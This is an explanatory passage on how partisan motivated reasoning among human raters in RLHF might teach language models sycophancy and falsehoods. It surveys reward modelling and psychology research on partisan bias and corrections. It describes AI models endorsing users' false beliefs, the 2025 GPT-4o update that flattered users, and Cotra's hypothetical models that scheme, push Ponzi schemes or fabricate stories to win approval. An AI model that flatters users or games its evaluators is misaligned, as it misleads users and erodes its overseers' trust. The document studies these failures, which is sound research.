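# Motivated reasoning among human raters as a source of untruthful AI models

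## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. On politically charged matters of fact, some of the people who judge the answers may favour the one that suits their side over the one that is true. Training could then pass that preference on to the model.

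Suppose a user tells a chatbot that climate change is a hoax and asks why the experts lie about it. The model writes two answers. The endorsing answer agrees and suggests that researchers exaggerate to protect their grants. The correcting answer says that the premise is false and explains how scientists know that the planet is warming and that human emissions are the main cause. A human rater who also believes that climate change is a hoax must then choose the better answer. Instructions to reward accuracy may not help much, because the endorsing answer looks like the accurate one to this rater. The example resembles prompts in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical study of the problem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026).

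### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Before people rate a language model's outputs, the developer pretrains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result "a document generator" with the biases of its source text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the wider field, divides the standard procedure after pretraining into three stages: fine-tuning on examples, reward modelling and optimisation.

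In the fine-tuning stage, the developer trains the model on good example answers so that it replies like an assistant. This already produces a usable chatbot. But it is hard to write a formula for a good answer, and much easier for a person to say which of two answers is better. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is a main reason for collecting comparisons.

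Reward modelling starts with comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. A rater here is anyone whose judgements of a model's answers go into its training, whether a paid worker or a user who clicks on the answer they like. Sometimes the rater also wrote the prompt, as in an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, where a worker holds a conversation with the model and picks between two candidate replies. This matters for the climate example because a rater who wrote the prompt is likely to hold the false belief in it.

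Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, the developer commonly reduces each judgement to which answer won and which lost. The collected records of prompts, winners and losers are the preference data. A slight preference and a strong one can therefore be recorded identically, as can a choice between two good answers and a choice between two bad ones. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative.

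The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. As the gap between them grows, the probability that the answer with the higher reward is preferred approaches 1.

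The formula also gives the difference in reward when the win rate is known. If answer A wins a share p of the comparisons, the difference is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If 100 raters compare the two climate answers and 60 choose the endorsing one, the difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of the false answer. A win rate of 73% would give a difference of about 1, and 90% about 2.2. Adding five points to both answers' rewards would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

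This calculation does not take into account which answer is true. The 0.41 summarises the raters' choices, and would be the same if the 60 raters had been right and the 40 wrong. The formula also gives the same result whether everyone in the pool wavers or 60 people firmly favour one answer and 40 firmly favour the other.

A developer rarely has a hundred ratings of the same pair of replies. The reward model is a neural network, and training adjusts it to assign the highest possible probability to the raters' choices across the whole dataset. It has to find features that many preferred replies share and apply them to prompts that no rater has seen. These features may include clear structure and factual accuracy. If raters regularly favour replies that agree with the prompt, the network can also learn to reward agreement, which Shapira and colleagues call an "agreement is good" heuristic.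 A bias that entered through climate questions could then affect answers about vaccines or crime statistics, depending on which features the network picks up.

The last stage, optimisation, changes the chatbot itself. The model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No human needs to read these answers. Developers subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of the starting model, to keep it from drifting into strange text that scores well. The weight of the reward relative to the penalty is called the optimisation pressure, written β. A larger β pushes the model harder towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which can enlarge a small bias in the ratings.

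In real projects, developers repeat this loop many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising preference data and reward models, and Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Developers also prefer comparisons between answers from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one. Raters in later rounds therefore judge answers from a model that earlier ratings have already changed.

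### Motivated reasoning, congenial claims and sycophancy

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. A person who wants a claim to be false may examine the argument for it closely and accept a weaker argument against it. They need not be lying, or even notice that they are treating the two arguments differently. A congenial claim is one that suits the political or group identity of the person judging it. Such claims can be true, and a rater who picks a correct answer because it flatters their party still adds a correct record to the preference data. The harm comes only when the congenial answer is false.

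Sycophancy is the tendency of a model, not a rater, to endorse what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. Researchers define it differently. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for any case in which a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways, including excessive praise for a user's poem. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly. They consider only prompts that convey a false belief, score each answer by how far it endorses that belief, and average the scores to measure the model's sycophancy. The belief may be explicit ("climate change is a hoax") or implied by a loaded question, and it may emerge over several messages.

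Motivated raters and sycophantic models can occur separately. Raters with no stake in a subject might still reward agreement because it seems polite, which would produce a sycophantic model without any motivated reasoning. Motivated raters can also teach a model a falsehood that it repeats whether or not it pleases the user. If raters compare answers to a neutral question about whether the planet is warming, and most prefer the answer that denies it, the model may learn to deny warming to everyone, including users who know it is happening.

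### Four ways to a false answer

When a chatbot says something false about a political subject, motivated rating is one explanation out of at least four:

- The model copies an error from its training text. A falsehood that appears often enough in the documents can reappear in the answers before any rater has seen them.
- The raters do not know the answer. They guess, or go by what they have heard, and some of their choices reward a mistake.
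- Persuasive writing takes the raters in. A fluent and confident answer beats a correct one that is clumsy or hedged.
- The raters favour what suits them. They choose the congenial answer where they would have spotted the same fault in an uncongenial one.

Raters who favour answers that suit them are hard to identify from preference data, because other causes can produce the same choices. If a rater picks an answer endorsing the claim that climate change is a hoax, the record looks the same whether they wanted the claim to be true, had never read about the climate or admired the prose. Errors from the training text make the cause even harder to identify, because both answers in a pair may repeat the same falsehood. Even a conscientious rater then rewards a false answer, whichever one they choose.

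Ignorance and motive are especially hard to tell apart when a rater already holds the false belief. One rater may have picked it up from a newspaper without caring about it, while another may defend it as part of belonging to a political camp. Both choose the answer that endorses it. The difference would show only if something changed, for example if both were given a reliable source on the question. The indifferent rater would have little reason to resist the source, but the committed one might find fault with it. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the data, because a fact sheet could correct the first rater's judgements and leave the second's unchanged.

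Existing definitions separate some of these cases. Shapira and colleagues exclude "competency failures", mistakes that a model makes even when the prompt signals no belief. This removes many errors copied from text, but it does not explain why raters rewarded agreement in the remaining cases. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, but this preference could come from the writing, the conclusion, or both.

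### Where the hypothesis came from

The general idea that human approval might train models to please rather than to inform goes back at least to September 2021, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra published the blog post *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra (2021) compared people training an AI system to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they come across, so they may be unable to tell "Saints", who want to help, from "Sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or "Schemers", who have plans of their own. Human evaluators are in the same position when they reward a model for behaviour that merely looks good. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model wins approval for large returns and learns to put its customers into Ponzi schemes.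 In another, a journalism model earns approval through readership and learns to fabricate outrageous stories.

Perez and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence for the idea. Sharma and colleagues summarise that work and similar studies as showing that assistants sometimes gave answers in line with the user's views, but mostly in proof-of-concept tests where users said they held a certain view. It remained unclear whether this also happened in realistic use and whether flaws in human preferences caused it. Sharma and colleagues investigated both questions, partly by auditing recorded preferences. Three years later, Shapira and colleagues still described the evidence on RLHF's role as mostly observational, because it did not cleanly separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of the optimisation that follows.

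The hypothesis about motivated raters is narrower than Cotra's. Her evaluators are generally fallible and approve of the wrong things because they cannot recognize them as wrong. The motivated-rater hypothesis also needs a premise from psychology, that people tend to err in favor of their political or group identity. When a large share of raters err in the same direction, their errors do not cancel out over thousands of ratings, as random errors partly would, and a reward model can learn them like any other regularity.

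### How far current training relies on human preferences

Developers still use human preferences to train models, although they now combine them with other signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data in the material for post-training, the name for everything after pretraining. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure under European rules, also lists such data for a family of models that includes Gemini 3.5 Flash.

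OpenAI's recent documents are less explicit. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) allows for training on people's interactions with ChatGPT but does not specify whether that includes their ratings. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention human preferences, but the section is so short that this omission is weak evidence either way. OpenAI's earlier *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. It describes training with several reward signals at once that cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them.

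In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The episode shows a large developer using users' approval directly in training, though the effect of the clicks can't be separated from that of the other changes.

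People outside the companies mostly don't know how much weight human judgements carry relative to other signals. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, with little transparency about the process. Lambert, whose book describes the field as of 2026, writes that nobody has published the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

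AI feedback replaces the human rater with another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which an AI evaluator picks the better of two answers and its choices serve as the preference data. This is far cheaper than human labour and removes the individual rater's motives from the comparison, but the review warns that biases in the AI judge can also distort training. If human ratings helped to train the judge, it may have picked up some of their slant. Developers who reuse a reward model can also inherit its biases. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a stage called RLHF that uses no new human labels. An existing public reward model supplies every score, so the scores reflect any biases that model acquired from its own training data.

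Training on automatically checked tasks relies less on human judgment. A program can test whether code runs, whether a mathematical answer is right or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, and reward the model accordingly. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a false answer scores well on such a task, the problem is best understood as a badly specified test, whereas a systematic bias in the reward in preference-based training reflects the people who gave the feedback. Much of the progress in reasoning models has come from checkable tasks. A conversation with someone who thinks climate change is a hoax is harder to check this way, because a good reply has to get the facts right and also choose what to explain, how firmly and in what tone. For replies like that, developers still rely on raters, or on AI judges in their place.

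## How political identity affects judgements of fact

The motivated-rater hypothesis assumes that people judge factual questions partly by which answer favours their political side. Researchers usually test this by showing people evidence that differs only in whether its conclusion favours their side, and comparing their judgements.

Much of this research concerns identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who did much to develop the idea, argues that such reasoning can serve a person's own interests. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on gun laws, so they lose little by being wrong, but they can lose a good deal if their opinion offends their friends and colleagues.

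People can want to be accurate and also want a particular conclusion. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the wish for the conclusion prevails. They suggest that this is more likely when a belief is more central to someone's sense of who they are. Even a report that coffee is unhealthy might provoke motivated reasoning in someone who thinks of themselves as a coffee drinker.

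### The motivated numeracy experiment

The best-known experiment on identity-protective cognition uses a table of four numbers. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked Americans to interpret the results of a fictitious study. In one version the study tested a cream for a skin rash, and participants had to work out whether the cream made the rash better or worse. These invented figures show why that is harder than it looks:

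| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 50 |
| Did not use the cream | 90 | 10 |

The two groups differ in size, so the reader has to compare proportions. In this table, 80% of the people who used the cream got better, against 90% of those who did not use it, so the cream did harm. A hasty reader notices the 200 and concludes that the cream works.

In the other version, the same numbers described the effect of a gun-control law on crime. The researchers randomly varied which conclusion the numbers supported, so the correct reading suited some participants' politics and went against others'.

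Kahan and colleagues wanted to know why the public keeps disagreeing about risks when good evidence is easy to find. If the cause is a poor grasp of data, people with high numeracy (the ability and inclination to use numbers) should disagree less about the gun study. If the cause is identity, they might disagree more, because they can apply their skill selectively. Readers who like the answer they see at first glance in the table can stop there, while those who dislike it have a reason to keep going and, if they are good with numbers, will discover that their first reading was wrong.

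The results supported the identity explanation. When the data were about a skin cream, the most numerate participants did substantially better than the rest. When the data were about a gun ban, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, with the widest split among the most numerate. On the gun-ban problem, their skill helped them only when the correct answer suited their politics. If this holds generally, a developer who hires cleverer raters could end up with more partisan preference data.

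### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful independent replication, in Australia, three mixed results and six failures. Kahan and Peters had responded to earlier failures by suggesting that small convenience samples might not represent ordinary Americans well enough to reveal the effect.

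Stagnaro and colleagues designed an experiment to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel chosen by probability sampling to represent the American population. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes, with the same numbers Kahan's team had used.

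Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their political identity. Numeracy also improved accuracy, but by almost the same amount for congenial and uncongenial results. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the results leaned in the opposite direction to Kahan's. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when they liked the result, compared with 2 points for people above the average, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The results on taxation came closest to Kahan's pattern, but they were not significant either.

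Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no political effect. They tested 1,500 Americans in late October 2020, days before a presidential election. Each participant read a table about a skin cream and another about the pandemic, which for most participants covered a charged topic: lockdowns, masks, vaccination or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. Democrats and Republicans interpreted the data about equally well whichever conclusion it supported, and numeracy did not change this.

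The researchers had to guess which result each party would welcome, which was not always obvious. For example, Kamala Harris, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had voiced doubts about any vaccine the Trump administration might release. A wrong guess could have hidden an effect when the researchers pooled the four topics, but they also tested each topic separately and found no significant party difference in either direction.

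Some participants received a table of data on a politically neutral question, whether a dry cough is more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu. When the data showed that it was, 84% read the table correctly, but 91% got it wrong when the researchers reversed the data. Most people seem to have answered from what they already believed about coughs rather than from the table.

Paying people for accuracy has not made the original finding replicate. Stagnaro and colleagues count a 2022 experiment by Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, which tested how incentives affect people's reading of COVID-19 data, as a failed replication.

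The claim that skilled reasoners are the most partisan therefore has weak support. A developer has little reason to avoid numerate raters, since numerate participants made fewer mistakes in the largest of these tests, even when the correct answer was politically unwelcome. But numeracy did not close the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results in that test, so hiring numerate raters would not remove the bias. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that this gap does not appear on every topic that divides the parties.

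### The average across 51 experiments

A single experiment can mislead, and tables of numbers are an unusual kind of evidence. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants in total. It included only experiments that gave people nearly identical information and varied whether that information favoured their political views.

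In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to rate the methods of fictitious studies on whether executions deter murder. The researchers switched the results but kept the methods the same, and both groups rated studies more highly when the results supported their own view. In a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Democrats and Republicans read identical welfare policies and liked a policy better when they were told that their own party in Congress supported it.

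Across all 51 experiments, the average correlation between congeniality and a favourable judgement was r = 0.245. A value of 0 would mean that congeniality made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that it decided every judgement. If people judged half of the studies they read to be sound, a correlation of 0.245 would mean that they approved about 62% of the congenial ones and 38% of the uncongenial ones. On the same scale, the 9.3-point gap in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues is roughly 0.1.

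The gap between these two figures may arise because interpreting a table has a correct answer that anyone can calculate, while judging the quality of a study is more subjective. A rater's comparison of two long chatbot answers is usually more like judging a study. The 16 experiments that used scientific information averaged 0.268, slightly more than the rest, so bias was no weaker when the content was scientific.

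The estimate of 0.245 may also be too high. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, about half the 0.266 of the published ones, as one would expect if researchers and journals tend to leave weak results unpublished. A separate check for missing small studies found no sign of this. Results also varied so much that Ditto and colleagues expect the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between almost zero and 0.49. None of the features they tested, such as the topic or the type of participant, reliably explained the variation.

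A developer cannot use the average alone to estimate how biased raters are on a particular subject. The experiments also asked people to judge evidence or policies, whereas an answer that corrects someone tells them that something they just said is false.

### Whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased

Ditto and colleagues mainly wanted to compare bias in liberals and conservatives, and found almost no difference, with average correlations of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Research going back to 1950 links conservatism to rigid thinking and resistance to threatening information, which might suggest that conservatives would be more biased. Ditto and colleagues see no direct contradiction, because that research measures general tendencies, such as a need for order, while their experiments measure specific judgements. The psychologist John Jost, a prominent defender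 of the link between conservatism and rigidity, has accused researchers who look for symmetry of "Swiss-style neutrality". Ditto and colleagues reject the label, but agree with him that a preference for finding similarities can distort research as much as a preference for finding differences.

Their averages hide large differences within single experiments. In Kahan's gun-control data, the correlation was 0.35 for conservatives and only 0.07 for liberals. In a 2013 experiment on several social policies by Jarret Crawford and colleagues, liberals strongly favoured information that suited their politics, at 0.54, while conservatives leaned slightly against information that suited theirs. The more biased side may be the one that cares more about the subject. Ditto and colleagues suggest that conservatives might show more bias about threats and liberals more about inequality, but the meta-analysis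 had too few studies of each topic to test this properly.

The comparison is also limited because the researchers sorted participants into two camps and could not make sure that the liberals were as committed as the conservatives. In the five experiments that classified people by their opinion on the specific issue, conservatives showed much more bias than liberals (0.42 against 0.17), but five experiments are too few to settle the matter. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that most of the psychologists who choose the topics and write the materials are liberal. This could affect the results in ways that are hard to measure.

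Two political camps could be equally biased on average and still introduce different numbers of errors into training data, because the facts on any one question may favour one side. For example, the camp that denies the planet is warming will give more false ratings on that question, even if both camps are equally biased towards answers that suit them.

### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

Critics have objected that in nearly all of this research, a partisan gap need not come from any wish to reach a particular conclusion. People on different political sides have usually read different things and hold different beliefs before the experiment starts, and even fair-minded people with different prior beliefs would judge the same evidence differently.

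Suppose a study reports that a gun ban increased crime. Before seeing it, Ann thought there was a 90% chance that such bans reduce crime, and Bob thought there was a 10% chance. Both assume that the bans otherwise increase crime, that half of such studies are sound, that a sound study finds the right direction 90% of the time, and that an unsound one finds it half the time.

From Ann's point of view, a sound study would report an increase with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. For Bob the figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An unsound study would report an increase half the time. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the study is sound:

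Ann: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26%

Bob: 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

Two people can read the same study, follow the same rules and not care which answer is true, yet one may have good reason to trust the study much less than the other. An experimenter who saw only their ratings might mistake this difference for motivated reasoning.

Researchers have tried several ways round the problem. Ditto and colleagues favour experiments that ask people to rate a study's quality, and exclude those that only ask for their opinion on the issue after reading it. An opponent of the death penalty may reasonably remain opposed after reading one study that supports it, but their opposition should not affect how they judge the study's methods. This approach works best when the description of the study contains everything readers need to judge its methods. If they have to guess at hidden flaws, as Ann and Bob do,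 a surprising result is a reason to suspect the study.

Kahan's table avoids the guesswork because participants only have to say what the numbers show. Someone who is sure that gun bans work can still calculate that the figures support the opposite conclusion. But many people don't do the calculation. The participants who misread the data on dry coughs relied on their prior beliefs instead, and a partisan might do the same without any partisan motive.

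Stagnaro and colleagues measured prior beliefs and controlled for them statistically, which reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is good evidence that identity affects judgements in ways that prior beliefs alone do not explain. However, surveys measure such beliefs only roughly, so some of their influence may remain in the 8.1 points.

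The adjustment could also remove too much. In a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote, Kahan argues that a partisan's motive to agree with their group shapes both their prior beliefs and their reading of new evidence. The prior belief then looks like the cause of the biased reading, when the motive causes both. If Kahan is right, a researcher who subtracts the effect of prior beliefs also subtracts part of the effect of identity. Ditto and colleagues describe the difficulty as a catch-22, because experimenters can only change what people want to believe by giving them different information, and that information alone might explain any difference in their judgements.

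### Answers that people give without believing them

Some partisans may know the truth but engage in expressive responding, which means supporting their side with answers they do not sincerely believe. In their review of the evidence, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) call this cheerleading and give the example of a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under Barack Obama but tells a pollster that it rose.

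Bullock and Lenz distinguish this from two other ways of reaching the same answer. A Republican who does not know the figures may recall mainly things that make Obama look bad. Or they may sincerely try to be accurate, remember only Obama's party, and guess that things went badly because they think Democrats usually govern badly. Bullock and Lenz expect partisan answers to be more common among people who are unsure of the facts, since they have no firm knowledge to constrain their answers.

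Some surveys have found very large partisan gaps in answers to factual questions. In a 2010 poll, 57% of Republicans said that Obama was a Muslim, compared with 12% of Democrats. The gaps are much smaller on everyday questions about the economy, crime or public spending, with typical estimates of 12 to 15 percentage points.

If people give wrong answers only to support their party, a small payment for correct answers should make some of them stop. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna tested this in two experiments, published in 2015. They asked questions about the economy, such as the unemployment rate or the size of the federal debt, and paid some participants one or two dollars for each correct answer. Without payment, errors that favoured the participant's own party were 12 percentage points more common than errors that favoured the other. Payment cut the difference to 6 points.

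In the same year, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments with smaller rewards. One offered lottery entries worth about 17 cents for each correct answer, and the other paid between 10 cents and a dollar. Without payment, the partisan gaps were 12 and 15 points. Bullock and Lenz describe the effect of payment as similar to that in the study by Prior's team.

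These experiments also bear on the objection about priors, because payment changes people's incentives but not their prior beliefs. If the gaps came entirely from sincere differences in belief, payment would not shrink them. It cut them by half, so something else contributes. But this does not mean that half of the gap was insincere, because a reward can also make people think harder and search their memory more fairly.

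The half of the partisan gap that remained after payment may reflect sincere beliefs, honest guesses based on party, or party loyalty that two dollars was too little to outweigh. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes a later study in the *American Journal of Political Science* that found mostly genuine disagreement. Bullock and Lenz conclude instead that the gaps often do not reflect sincere, considered beliefs, though they admit that the causes are hard to separate.

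Like the unpaid participants, a person who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer loses nothing by approving a claim they know is false. But they may feel less need to show support for their party, because no pollster is asking for their views. Survey experiments can't show which of these matters more.

### Partisanship in fact-checking work

Checking facts for a website or a research project resembles rating a model's answers. In 2021 Twitter began piloting Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, which let selected users flag misleading tweets, write short fact-checks and rate other users' fact-checks. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand analysed the records and found that users' partisanship predicted their judgements far better than the content they were judging did.

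MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives the main figures. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a tweet by a Republican as one by a Democrat, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to check one by a Democrat. The ratings of other users' fact-checks were even more lopsided:

| Rater | Found Democrats' fact-checks helpful | Found Republicans' fact-checks helpful |
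|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Democrats preferred fact-checks written by Democrats by about 40 points, and Republicans preferred those written by Republicans by about 61. A difference in quality alone would not explain this, because both sides should then have preferred the same party's fact-checks. Selection could still explain part of the gap, because users chose what to rate and may have looked for weak fact-checks by their opponents.

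The flags had some value despite the partisan motives behind them. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that users had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. People who search for their opponents' mistakes often find real ones. The check covered only flagged tweets, so it could not show how many misleading tweets the same users left alone because the tweets came from their own side.

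In his doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), Soprano found no such party pattern among paid workers. He hired 302 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate the truthfulness of 180 political statements from the United States and Australia that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. He measured how far each worker's rating lay above or below the fact-checkers' verdict, and found no statistically significant relationship between this error and the combination of the worker's party and the speaker's (p = 0.112).

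Soprano concludes only that the test cannot settle the question. The test included Australian parties, about which few Americans have strong feelings, and this may have diluted any difference between Democrats and Republicans. Of the 2,742 people who started the task, 302 completed it, so the workers were also unusually persistent.

Another of his results looks more like motivated judgement. Workers tended to overrate statements by speakers they liked and to underrate those by speakers they disliked, with a correlation of 0.25. Liking may capture political loyalty better than a party label, because many people dislike some politicians in their own party. Workers could also have come to like a speaker because they believed the statement.

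The Australian statements show that a difference between parties can arise without partisanship. Workers overrated claims from the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 points on average and claims from its main rival, the Liberal Party, by 0.08. Hardly any of the workers can have been loyal to Labor, so perhaps its statements in this sample sounded more plausible. Accuracy can also vary with a worker's politics for reasons other than motive. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, liberal workers told true statements from false ones better than conservative workers did, but Democrats and Republicans did not differ.

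The contrast between Birdwatch and Soprano's experiment may come from differences in the work. Birdwatch users were volunteers who chose which tweets to judge, and the pilot attracted people who wanted to argue about tweets. Soprano's workers were paid to judge the statements they were given, and had to pass quality checks. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are more like the volunteers, and hired raters are more like the paid workers. The instructions can also make a difference. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments and Reduces Partisan Bias* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) found that liberal and conservative workers disagreed less along party lines when they had to look for evidence or review links that others had found.

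## Whether people accept corrections and whether they like them

A correction can change a rater's belief without winning their approval. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax could become less sure after reading the correction and still choose the answer that agreed with them, perhaps because it was more pleasant to read or seemed less biased. The preference data would record only the choice. Most research on corrections measures belief, so it cannot show by itself whether raters would reward a model for correcting them.

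### The backfire effect

An influential early study suggested that corrections could strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to correct. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 American undergraduates a mock news report about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Bush's words could leave the impression that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students' reports also described an official investigation, which had found that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active weapons programme just before the American invasion.

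The students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them before the troops arrived. Among conservatives, 32% agreed after reading the report without the correction and 64% after reading it with the correction. Among everyone else, the figures were 22% and 13%. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a "backfire effect". They suggested that people who dislike a correction may think of so many arguments against it that they end up with more reasons for their belief than they had before.

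Only 33 conservatives took part, split between the two versions of the report, so a few different answers could have changed the percentages a lot. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test a few months later with simpler wording, the correction worked on conservatives. The researchers could not say why, but the Bush administration had by then backed away from citing the weapons as a reason for the war, and conservatives may have cared less about the subject.

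In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016, revised 2017), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They used polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely, and found it on none of them. Poynter (2016) reported that an early version, covering 36 issues, did find backfire on one, the Iraqi weapons. That backfire disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the correction more simply.

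Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly shifted beliefs towards the facts on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Wood and Porter recruited these participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Soprano hired workers to judge political statements. This sample is a weakness in a study of voters, but less of a weakness for understanding paid raters, many of whom do similar work.

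A developer therefore has little reason to fear that correcting raters' false beliefs will harden those beliefs. Raters could still dislike answers that correct them, but Wood and Porter were not trying to measure that.

### How far corrections change beliefs, and for how long

Corrections have a real but modest effect on average. *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 20,963 participants, estimates the effect of political fact-checks at d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, this means that the average person who saw a fact-check held a more accurate belief than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was substantially weaker when the correction contradicted people's existing beliefs or ideology, as it would for a rater who holds the false belief in the prompt.

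Estimates also depend on what researchers count as success. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 75 studies on scientific misinformation, Chan and Albarracín concluded that debunking had not worked on average, with a d of 0.11 that was not significantly different from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Part of the disagreement concerns two easily confused quantities, how much a correction reduces a false belief and how much of the belief persists afterwards. In a published *Reply* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended their handling of the two and put the reduction at 0.39, rather higher than the figure for political fact-checks. Both quantities can be large, since a rater may move towards the truth after reading a correction and still, on balance, believe the false claim.

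Corrections often change beliefs only temporarily. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two experiments that followed 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed their beliefs immediately, but the effect had largely faded within two weeks unless the researchers sent reminders.

The fading of a correction's effect matters less for ratings than for public opinion, because a rater usually judges an answer minutes after reading it, when the effect is greatest. But in a project that lasts for months, a rater who accepted a correction about vaccines in one batch may have returned to the old belief before another vaccine question comes up.

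The rating task also differs from these experiments in that a rater comparing two climate answers reads the correction next to an answer arguing that climate change is a hoax. That answer may supply counterarguments that someone reading only a fact-check would have to think of themselves. The published averages may therefore overstate how much a correcting answer changes a rater's belief.

### Accepting a fact and keeping one's loyalties

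People can update a belief without changing the attitude that seemed to rest on it. Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood studied this during the 2016 presidential campaign. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), they reported that fact-checks of misleading claims by Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but had no measurable effect on how favourably they viewed him.

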